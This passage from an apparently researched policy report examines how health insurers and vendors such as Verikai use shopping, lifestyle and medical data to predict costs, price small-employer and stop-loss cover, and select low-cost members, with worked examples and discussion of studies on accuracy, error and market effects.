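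Bankruptcy may predict death partly because illness causes money trouble. The Louisiana study looked for that effect by tracking patients' credit scores after a hospital stay. A model can use the link whether the illness or the money trouble came first. But if a bankruptcy mainly reflects an illness that the insurer has already paid to treat, the broker's file adds little to its claims data.

### Predicting hospital visits and medical costs

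By 2006, consultants were promoting the use of marketing data in health insurance. *You are what you eat* (Stehno and Johns, 2006) argued that such data could reveal an individual's health risks. In 2012 the analytics company SAS worked with an unnamed major health insurer to predict costs from 1,500 pieces of data, including people's investments and types of car, according to ProPublica's *Health Insurers Are Vacuuming Up Details About You*. SAS said that ethnicity, television viewing and mail-order purchases could help to predict higher costs. ProPublica gives no accuracy figure, so its report does not show how much these items improved on predictions from age or past claims.

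In *Using Applied Machine Learning to Predict Healthcare Utilization Based on Socioeconomic Determinants*, Chen, Bergman and colleagues (2020) followed 138,115 patients of three health systems in Ohio, Georgia and Alabama who had at least one clinic, emergency or hospital visit in November 2018. They tried to predict who would enter hospital or visit an emergency department in the next 90 days. Their model used age, sex, race, public data about neighbourhoods and data about individuals bought from vendors such as Acxiom, Experian and TransUnion. It did not use diagnoses or past bills. The purchased data included indexes of people's internet searches about health conditions and their preferred ways of shopping, but no records of individual transactions. The model's AUC on held-out patients was 0.83.

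It is hard to tell how much of that came from the purchased data, because the researchers did not report results for a model without it. Air quality was the most important predictor, with more than twice the weight of income. The researchers had left out postcodes and states so that regional differences in hospital use would not affect the predictions. But with only three health systems in the study, local air quality might still have indicated which one a patient used. Shopping preferences had more weight than sex or ethnicity, and the researchers suggested that these preferences might reflect access to digital technology. All the researchers worked for Jvion, which sells a tool for finding high-risk patients.

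*Social Determinants of Health and High-Cost Utilization Among Commercially Insured Population* (2023) found that neighbourhood data did not improve predictions of which members would be among the most expensive 10% in their state the following year. The study covered about 3.1 million members of a large national insurer. A model with age and sex had an AUC of 0.666, and adding an index of local income, education, housing and employment did not change it. A model with the previous year's claims reached 0.819, with or without the index.

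The index was weakly linked to cost, and the direction of the link depended on age. Older people in well-off neighbourhoods were less likely to have high costs than those in poor ones, while children in well-off neighbourhoods were more likely to, possibly because they had better access to care. The average conditions on someone's street were therefore of little use for ranking individuals. The study did not test broker files on individuals, which might predict cost better, and it excluded the costs of cancer and transplants.

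Information that people gave about themselves has been more useful. Boscardin, Gonzales and colleagues studied 8,917 employees of Safeway, a supermarket chain that funded its own health plan, in *Predicting cost of care using self-reported health status data* (2015). Their model of future high costs had an AUC of 0.63 with demographic data and records of past care, and 0.70 when they added the employees' own reports of their health.

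*Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* (Carroll, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for 61,850 Medicaid members in and around Chicago. The care organisation that built the model surveyed members about their health and obstacles to treatment, then combined their answers with claims, care managers' notes and alerts about hospital visits. Among people enrolled for more than a year, 41% of those with the highest 5% of scores were also in the top 5% for spending, compared with 29% for a standard formula using claims and demographic data.

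The comparison does not separate the effect of the survey from the effects of the hospital alerts and the newer statistical method. Most of the researchers worked for the organisation that developed the model. Neither this study nor Safeway's tested broker data, but both suggest that an insurer looking for members who need help could learn a good deal by asking them, without buying data about them.

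These studies, published between 2015 and 2023, used standard regressions or machine learning methods that are now several years old. Newer AI models may find patterns that the older ones missed, but they still cannot use information missing from the data. Carroll and colleagues also point out that some health spending is random. For example, an insurer cannot predict from purchase records who will be hit by a car.

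### What shopping habits reveal

In models Draaghtel had worked on, golf, boats and saltwater fishing licences were associated with more claims for skin cancer, presumably because all three involve time in the sun. Gambling was associated with more diabetes claims, and an interest in dieting with more claims for depression, but these links are harder to interpret.

Draaghtel also compared rates of cardiovascular disease by favourite interest. The disease affected 0.60% of runners, 3.02% of anglers and 4.55% of people who grew flowers. Gardeners are probably older than runners on average, and people with heart trouble may have given up running, so gardening itself is unlikely to be the cause. If a model already includes age, adding the hobby would therefore improve its predictions less than the raw percentages suggest.

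In a later Milliman paper, *Socioeconomics and morbidity*, Whittal and Weaver (2018) adjusted for age and sex and still found that people who bought plus-size or "big and tall" clothing were less healthy than average, while runners were healthier. People interested in low-fat cooking or reading about health had above-average risk, perhaps because some of them were already trying to deal with an illness. An insurer that took these interests as signs of good health would have wrongly expected these people to be cheap to insure. Whittal and Weaver did not report how accurately any of these habits predicted costs.

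Detailed purchase records can help forecast illness across whole populations. *Shopping Data for Population Health Surveillance*, a research review, describes how sales of remedies for pain, stomach trouble and coughs predicted seasonal illnesses such as influenza up to four weeks ahead. Sales of non-prescription medicines also improved weekly forecasts of deaths from respiratory disease in England. A jump in cough-medicine sales across a city can signal an outbreak even though many buyers are shopping for a child or partner and few will need hospital care. The review suggests that changes in one person's purchases might also give early warning of disease, but these population forecasts are not evidence of that.

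### Why most of the people flagged are not costly

In a hypothetical example, an insurer scores 10,000 people, 5% of whom will have very high costs next year. The score correctly flags 60% of the high-cost people and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else.

| | High-cost | Not high-cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 1,425 | 1,725 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,075 | 8,275 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

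Of the 1,725 people the score flags, only 300 (17%) are high-cost. People with ordinary costs outnumber high-cost people by 19 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms. The score also misses 200 high-cost people.

If the scores of high-cost people and of everyone else follow bell curves of the same width, these error rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.82. The national insurer's model achieved roughly the same with a full year of claims, so this result is not unusually bad. The results of Chen and colleagues look similar when expressed as shares of patients. They flagged the 30% of patients with the highest scores, and this group included 79% of those who later went to hospital or an emergency department. But only 4.7% of all patients had such a visit, so about 12% of the flagged patients did.

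The insurer can still make money from the score. Suppose each high-cost person needs $42,000 of care and everyone else needs $2,000. The flagged people then cost about $8,960 each on average, three times as much as the people who were not flagged. If a nurse's call costs $200, calling all 1,725 flagged people costs $345,000 and takes a few minutes from the 1,425 who did not need a call. If the calls save $2,000 for each of the 300 high-cost people, the insurer saves $600,000, for a net gain of $255,000. Calling all 10,000 people would cost $2 million and save only $1 million.

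If an insurer used these predictions to set prices, the same mistakes would lead it to overcharge some people. An insurer that was free to charge every flagged person $8,960 would exactly cover the group's medical costs, but 1,425 of those people would pay more than four times the cost of their own care.

Milliman rated Ruth Ann Woodley's household 5% costlier than average, but the couple's actual costs had for several years been lower than the standard estimate, probably by half or more. Woodley accepted that two people could not disprove a model, but said it had overestimated her risk "quite a bit".

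### Small gains in accuracy can still be profitable

*Nontraditional Variables in Health Care Risk Adjustment* (Mehmud, 2013) argues that statistical accuracy is the wrong measure of what such data is worth to an insurer. The official risk-adjustment formula gives everyone with diabetes in the same type of plan the same extra weight, although some cost hardly more than people without diabetes and others cost far more. Any trait that helps to separate the low-cost group from the high-cost group has financial value, even if it barely improves the overall ranking.

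Mehmud measured that value with the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims. In an invented example, the average person costs 1.00 and the average premium is 1.20, with the difference covering administration and profit. Insurer A attracts the more profitable half of the market, whose average risk score is 0.85 but whose average cost is only 0.80. Insurer B gets the other half, with an average score of 1.15 and an average cost of 1.20.

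Loss ratio of A = 0.80 ÷ (1.20 × 0.85) = 78%

Loss ratio of B = 1.20 ÷ (1.20 × 1.15) = 87%

The gap of nine percentage points is bigger than a typical insurer's profit margin. Mehmud's full report, *Nontraditional Variables in Healthcare Risk Adjustment* (2013), calculated the gap for more than 30 real traits, using a federal survey of people's lives and medical spending. It was 5.3 points for years of education, 4.0 for family size and 3.7 for marital status. An insurer would probably gain less in practice, because the calculation assumes it can attract exactly the half of the market it wants. The traits also came from people's survey answers, which are likely to be more accurate than a broker's guesses.

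Gau and colleagues applied a similar test to an actual lifestyle score in a sample of more than half a million members. They removed the effect of age and sex, then sorted people into three groups by score. After risk adjustment, the expected loss ratios were 74%, 77% and 87%. On $6,000 of revenue per person, claims would come to $4,440 in the best group and $5,220 in the worst, a difference of $780. The calculation was for a hypothetical plan under the federal formula for 2014, and the paper does not list the items in the score. This is still direct evidence, from an insurer's own staff, that a lifestyle score could identify differences in profit that remained after risk adjustment.

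### Errors in the files and in the tests

Some errors arise when data is matched to the wrong person. A broker may confuse a father and son who share a name and address, or list a former tenant's habits under the current tenant's name. Glab and Niemerg acknowledge that consumer data cannot be tied uniquely to one individual, and partly for that reason they consider it unsuitable for underwriting or pricing. One of the two files on the Woodley household listed only one resident, although a married couple lived there.

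Brokers' files on individuals also include facts about other people. Glab and Niemerg note that some items in a file may describe the individual and others the household or the postcode. One vendor's salesman joked to ProPublica, "God forbid you live on the wrong street these days." Milliman's model lowered the Woodleys' predicted costs for chronic lung disease and tobacco-related cancers partly because people in their area reported more interest in reading the Bible and other devotional books. The model did not use the couple's own reading habits.

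Even a well-matched file can become less predictive over time, which analysts call drift. Mail-order shopping may have set some customers apart when SAS did its work in 2012, but it is less informative once most people shop online. A model trained on the old pattern will keep using it until someone retrains the model or checks it against recent results.

The reinsurer RGA examined version 4.0 of a Milliman score that uses prescription, medical and credit data to predict deaths among life-insurance applicants. RGA warned that cut-offs chosen for version 3.0 might no longer work as intended because the new version distributes scores differently. An insurer that kept its old cut-off could place more applicants in a worse risk class even if their health had not changed.

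Outsiders can check few of the problems with these predictions, because vendors control much of the evidence. RGA called its analysis independent, but Milliman supplied the data. LexisNexis declined to share the methods behind its health scores. A useful outside test would score the same people with and without the purchased data, follow them into a later year, and count how many people each score had wrongly flagged as costly.

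## Using behavioural scores to set premiums and terms of coverage

Vendors have sold scores built partly from shopping and lifestyle records to insurers that price health cover for small employers. One of them, Verikai, advertised this use from 2019, and customers quoted in its publicity said they used its product to price groups. No public evidence shows that a particular employer paid more because of what its workers bought. Several other companies sell software that predicts workers' medical costs, but they rely mainly on medical and prescription records rather than behavioural data.

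### Quotes, refusals, exclusions and lasers

An underwriter who expects a group of workers to be expensive to insure can quote a higher price, decline to quote, or offer a policy that excludes a condition, a treatment or a person.

Stop-loss insurers can also apply a "laser" to one named person. According to *Q3 2026 Trends Focus* (2026), from the benefits consulting firm Segal, the insurer either excludes that person from the stop-loss policy or covers them only above a higher deductible, which is the amount the employer must pay before the insurer contributes. A laser changes the employer's specific cover. FAIR Health (2024) explains that specific policies cover any one person whose bills pass a threshold, while aggregate policies cover the whole workforce's bills above a combined threshold.

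Suppose a firm with 20 workers has a stop-loss threshold of $50,000 per person, and one worker needs $300,000 of cancer treatment. The firm would normally pay $50,000 and the stop-loss insurer $250,000. If the insurer had set a laser of $250,000 on that worker, the firm would pay $250,000 and the insurer $50,000. The worker would still be in the health plan on the same terms as everyone else, but the plan would depend on the firm's ability to find an extra $200,000.

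### Markets where insurers may price on health

Behavioural scores are most useful for pricing when insurers are allowed to consider health but know little about the customer. This is often the case with small employers that leave the ACA's community-rated market, many of which buy level-funded plans.

In a typical arrangement, a firm might pay $500 a month for each worker, of which $250 goes into a fund for medical claims, $170 buys stop-loss insurance and $80 covers administration. If claims are low, the firm may get some of the fund back at the end of the year. If they are high, the stop-loss insurer pays the excess. An underwriter's forecast can affect the size of the fund and the price of the stop-loss policy.

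The share of covered workers at small firms who were in level-funded plans rose from 6% in 2018 to 38% in 2023, according to KFF figures cited in *Employers Are Flocking to Level Funding* (Worth, 2025). It was still 38% in 2026, so the growth seems to have levelled off. *Half the small-group market has left ACA plans* (Rosanes) uses a wider measure from the Congressional Budget Office, which covers self-insured and other plans outside community rating. These plans held 18% of small-group enrolment in 2014 and 46% in 2024.

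Some small firms and self-employed people can buy cover through an association health plan, which a trade or professional group arranges for its members. CBO (2026) points out that such plans could use members' occupations as a proxy for their health. An insurer allowed to price on health directly has little reason to consider only occupation. Insurance rating rules would not prevent it from trying shopping habits as well, though laws on privacy, credit reporting and discrimination might.

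Insurers may also use predicted costs to set premiums for large employers, but behavioural data is less useful there. A firm with 2,000 workers has years of medical bills that show what their care usually costs. Consumer data probably adds little to such records, as Milliman's mortality study suggests.

Insurers selling short-term plans can underwrite individuals based on their health. Federal rules limit these plans to four months including renewals, but the government has suspended enforcement, according to NAIC's *Short-Term Limited-Duration Health Plans* (2026). As a result, insurers can apparently sell policies lasting up to 36 months again, as the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2025) reported. With a longer policy, a customer who falls ill doesn't have to reapply a few months later and risk being refused. Longer policies also keep healthy customers out of the ACA pool for longer.

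A short-term insurer could in principle reject an applicant because of a score built from shopping records, but the documented practice is conventional medical screening.

### From an employee list to a price

A small employer usually starts by asking a broker for quotes, and the first price may be provisional. When Vericred, a company that connects insurers to brokers' software, added level-funded plans in 2020, it offered "illustrative" quotes that were subject to underwriting. Its first partners were Humana and All Savers, a subsidiary of UnitedHealthcare. Vericred's announcement is evidence that large insurers underwrite these plans, but it does not include what data they use.

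To get a final price, the employer supplies a census, a list of the workers and family members to be covered. A vendor such as Verikai looks for each person in its database, gives each one a risk score and a predicted claims cost, and can combine the results into a score for the group. The insurer compares that score with its manual rate, the standard price it would charge if it knew little about the group beyond age, sex and location.

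In a hypothetical firm of ten workers, the manual rate is $7,000 per worker. The vendor finds eight of them and scores six at 0.8, one at 1.2 and one at 4.0, where 1.0 is average. It assigns 1.0 to the two it cannot find.

Group score = (6 × 0.8 + 1.2 + 4.0 + 2 × 1.0) ÷ 10 = 1.2

Price per worker = 1.2 × $7,000 = $8,400

If the worker with a score of 4.0 had scored 1.0 instead, the group score would be 0.9, the price would be $6,300, and the firm's bill would be $21,000 a year lower. In a firm of 1,000 workers, the same change would lower the bill by only $21 per worker.

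An error about one person therefore affects a small firm far more than a large one. Such errors are common because most people flagged by a cost model do not turn out to be expensive. The underwriter might also refuse to cover a group because of its score. If the insurer declines every group above 1.15, for example, the firm gets no quote because of one worker's score. An insurer that receives only the group score cannot tell the employer which worker raised it or whether the underlying record was correct.

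### Verikai's behavioural scores

Verikai, a San Francisco company founded in 2018, sold its first score to insurers that wanted to quote small groups faster and more profitably. In its launch announcement, Verikai (2019) advertised a database of 250 million people with more than 4,000 attributes for each, from sources including purchasing history, affluence, demographics and healthcare. Its founder, Hari Sundram, argued that an insurer should know how people with a medical condition "are going to behave" as well as what the condition is.

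Verikai presented the score as a replacement for the usual ways of judging a small group's risk, which were buying prescription histories or asking workers to complete health questionnaires. It considered the histories too limited and the questionnaires burdensome. Its own system needed only the group's census and, according to the announcement, returned scores in real time.

A later fact sheet from Verikai listed more than 40 insurers and managing general underwriters (firms that price and issue policies on an insurer's behalf) as partners. Stealth Partners, a customer quoted in it, recommended the product for small groups with few or no past claims.

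Tim Johnson, president of another customer, Stone Mountain Risk, said Verikai had found "every condition or drug that would have impacted the groups pricing". This is good evidence that a customer used the product in pricing, but not that anyone's purchases changed a price, because Verikai could have found the illnesses and medicines from medical records alone.

In February 2024 Verikai began selling the medical and behavioural parts of its system as two products. CaptureHealth calculated a risk score from medical claims and health histories, and Capture360 added "hundreds of thousands" of behavioural and social factors. An insurer could therefore be a Verikai customer without using behavioural data to price anyone. In its announcement, Verikai called Capture360 the most accurate score on the market but gave no figures comparing it with CaptureHealth, which would have shown what the behavioural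 data contributed.

Verikai also sought other buyers through an online marketplace where, it says, brokers could run a report on a group and find underwriters willing to cover it, without needing past claims. In September 2024 it began offering both products to professional employer organisations, which handle payroll and benefits for many small firms.

American Financial Group (AFG), an insurance company, bought Verikai for $120 million and promised to keep it independent. In 2023 AFG wrote down the investment by $26 million because the business supported by Verikai's technology had grown more slowly than projected, according to AFG's *Goodwill and Other Intangibles* (2026).

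AFG stopped running Verikai as an independent company in mid-2025, according to Coverager's *AFG winds down Verikai as a standalone business*. Verikai's website is offline. AFG kept a few technology employees to support its insurer Great American's medical stop-loss business and other internal projects. Some of Verikai's methods may therefore survive in stop-loss underwriting, but the report does not establish whether Great American uses behavioural data.

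No independent test of Verikai's scores appears to have been published. The company supplied testimonials and broad claims of accuracy, neither of which shows how many groups it wrongly scored as expensive. Its slow growth might mean that insurers found the scores inaccurate, too costly or legally risky, or that they preferred medical data.

### Vendors that rely on medical records

Other vendors follow almost the same steps as Verikai but match employers' lists of workers to different records. HealthVerity matches them to medical and pharmacy claims and laboratory results, then produces risk scores for health, stop-loss and other group insurance. Gradient AI's system, sold to group health and stop-loss insurers, looks for combinations of illnesses and prescription patterns that may lead to high costs. The table compares the data these companies emphasise.

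| Product | Records the vendor emphasises | Type of underwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Verikai Capture Score (2019) | Healthcare, purchases, affluence and other behaviour | Medical and behavioural |
| Verikai CaptureHealth (2024) | Medical claims and health histories | Medical |
| Verikai Capture360 (2024) | The same records, plus behavioural and social factors | Medical and behavioural |
| Gradient AI | Illnesses, prescriptions and other health data | Medical |
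| HealthVerity | Medical and pharmacy claims, laboratory results | Medical |
| Merit Predict | Clinical indicators, costly drugs and projected spending | Medical |

Merit Medicine, founded in 2022, makes the last product in the table and has published a test of its model. According to Coverager's *Merit Medicine says AI underwriting model could cut stop-loss loss ratios*, the company applied the model to 19 employer groups, with 16,823 members, that a national stop-loss insurer had covered. Six groups had produced significant losses, and the four groups the model ranked as the highest risks were all among them. Four groups picked at random would all be loss-makers about once in 258 tries.

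Merit calculated that excluding or repricing the high-risk groups would have cut the insurer's loss ratio from 83.6% to 55%. Axene Health Partners, an actuarial firm, validated the analysis. But the sample was small, and the insurer had lost $2.3 million on one group alone, so a slightly different set of employers could have produced a much smaller reduction.

The study also shows that an insurer might use an accurate forecast to turn away employers with sick workers or charge them more. The improvement came from doing this, and nobody's medical care became cheaper. However, Merit's model used clinical information, so the study is not evidence for behavioural underwriting.

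A vendor that can match most workers to their prescriptions and medical bills probably has less need for data on their shopping habits, which may explain why Verikai eventually made behavioural data an addition to a medical score. Medical underwriting also raises serious privacy questions, since a diagnosis can be more sensitive than a shopping list.

### Reports of more lasers in 2026

BenefitsPRO (2026) reported in April that new prediction tools might be encouraging stop-loss insurers to use more lasers. The report relied on an email from one executive, John Thornton of the stop-loss insurer Amalgamated Life. Thornton said carriers were using lasers more often because claims above $1 million had become more frequent and data technology had improved. The data was "more detailed claims information", not records of purchases or web browsing.

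Other firms in the market have seen the same increase. *As the stop-loss market hardens, renewal protections matter more than ever* (2026), by the benefits consultancy Mercer, reported that insurers were more often refusing to quote and were placing more lasers on people with continuing claims. Stop-loss premiums for Mercer's clients rose by an average of 23% at the January 2026 renewal, and even groups with good records paid 15% more. Mercer attributed the harder terms to larger and more frequent claims, which had reduced insurers' profits.

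Employers can ask for a contract that prevents new lasers at renewal. Segal recommends combining this with a limit on premium increases, because an insurer that cannot set a laser could otherwise recover the expected cost by raising the premium for the whole group.

A behavioural score would be a weak basis for a laser. An underwriter who knows that a worker is receiving a $500,000 drug can estimate next year's bill with some confidence. A score based on someone's hobbies and household income might suggest above-average costs, but it could not identify the rare person who will need $1 million of treatment. Such a score is more likely to affect the price for a whole group, where the insurer only needs to be right on average.

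### How much of a forecast reaches the premium

Insurers do not always pass all of the expected cost on to the customer, even when they have a good forecast and may legally use it. The best evidence comes from the small-group market before the ACA's community rating applied. In *Reclassification Risk in the Small Group Health Insurance Market*, Fleitas, Gowrisankaran and Lo Sasso (2025) studied more than 12,000 employers and 300,000 members insured by one large company in ten states between 2012 and 2015.

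Reclassification risk is the danger that a person's premium will rise, or their cover get worse, because a lasting illness has made them more expensive to insure. In one example, a firm has five workers, and one develops an illness that costs $25,000 a year. If the insurer passes on the whole cost, the firm pays an extra $5,000 a year per worker, including for the four who are well.

To measure how much of higher expected costs the insurer passed on in premiums, Fleitas and colleagues calculated each person's risk score from the previous year's medical claims. They followed the same people over time and adjusted for some of them leaving the insurer. When a group's average score rose by one, a change equal to the average person's expected costs, its claims rose by $4,003 per person a year, but its premiums rose by only $436.

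Share passed on = $436 ÷ $4,003 = 11%

At that rate, the five-worker firm would pay about $550 more per worker rather than $5,000. But the researchers found a much stronger link when they also accounted for differences between customers. An extra point on the risk score then went with a premium $2,708 higher, or 68% of the added cost. They concluded that the insurer probably based a new customer's first price on its workers' health, then gave health much less weight at renewal.

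The insurer also cut premiums readily when a group became healthier but raised them much less when it became sicker. This resembles a "guaranteed renewability" contract, in which the insurer promises not to penalise customers for falling ill, but customers can still leave. The insurer therefore has to offer a healthier group a better price or risk losing it to a rival.

Fleitas and colleagues estimated the value of this restraint by calculating how much guaranteed income people would give up to avoid the financial risk of illness. Over ten years, this amount averaged $3,050 a year under the insurer's actual pricing, $1,950 under community rating and $4,500 if premiums fully reflected health. Compared with fully health-based premiums, the insurer's restraint therefore provided about 57% of the added protection that community rating would have given. Frequent switching between insurers reduced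 the benefit, because people who switched were likely to face health-based pricing again.

These results weaken the assumption that an insurer will use every prediction it can make. They are less reassuring about behavioural scores, which are most valuable at the first quote. At that point the insurer has no claims history and, on this evidence, prices most closely on health. A firm that looks for a cheaper level-funded plan every year may go through new-customer underwriting each time. The study covered only one insurer and used medical claims, so its percentages may not apply to today's level-funded plans or to scores based on purchases.

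### How outside plans can raise the price of the shared pool

Underwriting can affect firms that no insurer has scored. Suppose 100 equally sized firms share a community-rated pool. Half cost $5,000 per worker to insure and half cost $9,000, so every firm pays $7,000 per worker, ignoring administration and profit. Sellers of level-funded plans then use scores to find 30 of the cheaper firms and offer them coverage for $6,000 per worker.

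New premium in the pool = (20 × $5,000 + 50 × $9,000) ÷ 70 = about $7,860

The 30 firms that leave save $1,000 per worker, and their new insurers keep another $1,000 above expected claims. The 70 that stay pay about $860 more per worker. Total medical costs have not changed, so the extra money paid by the firms that stay equals the combined gains of the firms that left and their insurers. The 20 cheaper firms still in the pool now have even more reason to leave. If they all go, the premium for the remaining firms rises to $9,000.

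The scores do not have to be very accurate to have this effect. If six of the 30 firms that leave are actually expensive, the pool's premium still rises to about $7,510. The outside plans have an average cost of $5,800 and a price of $6,000, so they still make money.

Firms can also return to the community-rated pool, and ACA insurers must accept them at the community rate however ill their workers have become. The insurance broker USI tells employers with healthy staff that level funding offers "a pathway out of the community-rated pool", and that they can return to the fully insured market the next year if their claims worsen. If five of the 30 firms in the first example returned after their costs rose to $9,000, the pool's premium would increase again, to about $7,930.

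*Simulating the future impact of shifts to level-funded plans* (Perlman, Kartchner and Jensen, 2025), a Milliman study, used data on Blue Cross Blue Shield of Louisiana's small-group customers to simulate how employers would choose between ACA and level-funded plans. A companion paper, *Analyzing the impact of shifts to level funded plans* (2025), warned that if healthier groups left, premiums could rise for those that remained.

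Blue Cross paid for the research and had a stake in the findings. Murrello's *SIIA 2025 Policy Re Cap* reports that it was also promoting a Louisiana bill to ban stop-loss sales to employers with 50 or fewer workers, and describes how a trade association for self-insured plans helped to get the ban removed. The basic mechanism is the same whoever funded the research, but the size of its effect depends on which firms switch and how much their workers cost to insure.

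None of this evidence isolates the effect of behavioural data. Insurers can identify firms with healthier workers from questionnaires, prescription histories or past claims, and the growth in level-funded plans began before Verikai launched its score. Behavioural data could speed up the process by helping insurers assess firms without claims histories, but nobody has published an estimate of how many firms moved to level-funded plans because of it.

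### The case for underwriting small firms

Supporters of underwriting argue that a small firm with healthy workers should not have to pay for illness among other firms' workers. In the example, a firm that costs $5,000 per worker pays $7,000 under community rating. A lower premium could let it raise wages or keep providing health insurance. Verikai said its mission was to help small businesses get affordable benefits. Sabrina Corlette, a health insurance researcher at Georgetown University who favours tighter rules, accepts that level-funded plans offer lower premiums to young, healthy groups, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Expert*.

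In a 2026 paper described by BenefitsPRO (2026), Corlette argues that level-funded plans cut costs mainly by helping employers avoid rules that protect other people, namely state benefit requirements and limits on health-based underwriting. The plans can then draw younger, healthier groups away from insurers that must accept everyone. A firm that benefits this year may later need the shared pool those insurers cover, if one of its workers becomes seriously ill.

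The argument depends partly on what healthy firms would do without the cheaper plans. If the 30 firms in the example would otherwise stay in the pool, their departure costs the remaining firms $860 per worker. If they would instead have dropped health insurance rather than pay $7,000, they would have left the pool anyway, and level-funded plans keep their workers insured at no extra cost to anyone else. Corlette acknowledges that some employers might stop offering cover if states restricted these plans.

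North Carolina bars stop-loss insurers from selling to employers with fewer than 26 employees or setting deductibles below $20,000 for an individual. Corlette considers the state evidence that regulation can put insured and self-funded plans on a more equal footing. Few states ban stop-loss sales altogether, according to CBO's cost estimate for H.R. 6703, which would override state laws that prevent group health plans from buying stop-loss cover.

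Insurers' other main argument is that automated scores reduce paperwork. A small employer may have no claims history to show an insurer, and workers may dislike answering detailed questions about their health. But a vendor can avoid questionnaires by matching the census to medical records, as HealthVerity does, so convenience alone does not justify using shopping data. Workers who fill in a questionnaire also know what they have told the insurer and can correct a wrong answer, whereas they are unlikely to know that a data broker's record of their purchases contributed to their employer's quote.

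Verikai also argued that behavioural data could correct unfair assumptions about individuals. In its fact sheet, it claimed that insurers relying on age and sex alone would charge a 25-year-old woman one of the highest premiums. This is wrong for ACA plans, where insurers may not consider sex and young adults pay some of the lowest adult premiums. In markets that allow pricing by sex, a more detailed score could lower the price for some young women, but it would raise the price for others predicted to cost more, including some whose records were wrong.

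## Attracting low-cost customers without changing the price

An insurer that must charge everyone the same premium can still raise its profit by influencing who joins. Economists have found that insurers try to do this in several ways, most of which do not require purchase or browsing records. They have not found that such records drive these efforts.

### The incentive as a formula

For any person who might join a plan:

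expected profit = premium + risk-adjustment transfer − expected cost, given everything the insurer knows

Once an insurer has set its premium, learning more about a person's habits changes only its estimate of what that person's care will cost. Behavioural data therefore helps the insurer select customers only when it predicts costs that the risk-adjustment transfer misses. In Medicare Advantage, the government's monthly payment replaces most of the premium and the transfer.

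Suppose a plan charges $6,000 and receives a transfer of $4,000 for each member with diabetes, who costs $10,000 on average. A shopping record that only reveals that someone has diabetes is worth nothing to the insurer, because the extra revenue already matches the extra cost. But suppose half of the people with diabetes cost $8,000 and the other half cost $12,000, and the transfer is the same for both. The insurer gains $2,000 on each member in the cheaper half and loses $2,000 on each in the other, so it would pay for a record that distinguished the two groups.

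The record does not have to be very accurate. If 70% of the people it marks as cheap really are:

Expected cost = 0.7 × $8,000 + 0.3 × $12,000 = $9,200

Expected profit = $6,000 + $4,000 − $9,200 = $800

If recruiting a member by post costs $400, the insurer makes $400 on each person it recruits this way. Without the record, it would lose $400 on each new member with diabetes.

The marketing method Draaghtel proposed in 2011 relied on a similar calculation. An insurer would compare each past member's actual costs with the costs predicted by a standard risk-adjustment model, then look for traits shared by members who had cost less than predicted. In one example, these members had household incomes of $60,000 to $124,999, owned at least two vehicles and spent frugally. The insurer could then buy consumer data to find similar people.

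Draaghtel called this a "win-win". If one plan can treat heart disease for $400 a month and chronic lung disease for $600, while a rival spends $500 on either, the first plan should look for heart patients. Total costs then fall and, if both plans provide equally good care, nobody is worse off. But an insurer may also gain on its heart patients because their disease is milder than other heart patients'. The calculation does not distinguish between efficient treatment and healthier patients, and frugal spending is not obviously connected to how well an insurer manages anyone's care.

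Draaghtel suggested finding heart patients by looking for people interested in flower gardening or walking for health. Few of the gardeners in the data had heart disease, so a mailing aimed at them would mostly reach people without it. The article did not report a campaign that had used this method.

### What happened when Medicare improved its formula

Until 2004 Medicare paid private plans mainly according to members' age, sex and other demographic traits, which explained about 1% of the variation in costs. It then phased in a formula that covered about seventy groups of diseases and explained 11%. Earlier research had concluded that insurers could predict at least 20% to 25% of the variation, so they could still predict costs better than the formula did.

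Brown, Duggan and colleagues, in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, studied the change using survey and claims records from 1994 to 2006. They compared people who left traditional Medicare, where the government pays medical bills directly, for private plans with people who stayed. Before 2004, those who left had cost $2,847 a year less than those who stayed. After 2004 that gap barely changed, although the risk scores of those who left had risen. Relative to the earlier period, their costs were over $1,200 lower than their scores predicted.

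A simplified example from the paper shows how this could happen. One third of people are healthy, one third have cancer in remission and one third are having chemotherapy. The old formula pays insurers the same amount for everyone, while the new one pays the average cost for each diagnosis. Insurers also spend money to attract a particular kind of person, and finding cancer patients in remission costs more than finding healthy people.

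| | Cost of care | Cost of attracting them | Old payment | Old profit | New payment | New profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Chemotherapy | 13 | 2 | 8 | −7 | 9.5 | −5.5 |

Under the old formula, the insurer pursues healthy people, and the government pays 3 more than their care costs. Under the new one, the insurer pursues people in remission, and the government overpays by 3.5. If the two groups of cancer patients cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the overpayment falls to 2.5. Whether the better formula saves money therefore depends on how widely costs vary among people with the same diagnosis. Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare agency from 2001 to 2003, said "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000" to explain why an insurer might now prefer a $50,000 patient.

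Brown and colleagues also looked for selection where the new formula made identifiable errors. The formula grouped breast, prostate and colorectal cancer together, although breast cancer cost about $1,900 less a year to treat than prostate cancer. After the change, women in this group became more likely to join private plans, while men did not. Hispanic people with a history of heart failure cost $3,500 less than Medicare would pay for them. Brown and colleagues suggested that insurers could aim advertisements at such groups, but could not establish that any insurer did. An insurer could also have found these patterns in its own claims files, without buying any data.

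Some of the selection may have come from members themselves, because sicker members were less satisfied with private plans and more likely to leave them. This helps explain why the plans had healthier members throughout the period, but not why costs fell relative to risk scores after 2004.

Later estimates disagree about how much selection remains. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* (van Kleef, Reuser and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found selection between traditional Medicare and private plans was largely, but not entirely, eliminated after risk adjustment. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research centre, found that the 16.9 million people who switched to private plans between 2006 and 2019 had cost substantially less than others with similar risk scores. It estimated that this led Medicare to overpay the plans by 14.4% in 2020. That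 figure reflects all the reasons people switched, so it does not measure how much insurers' targeting contributed.

### Advertising to healthy people

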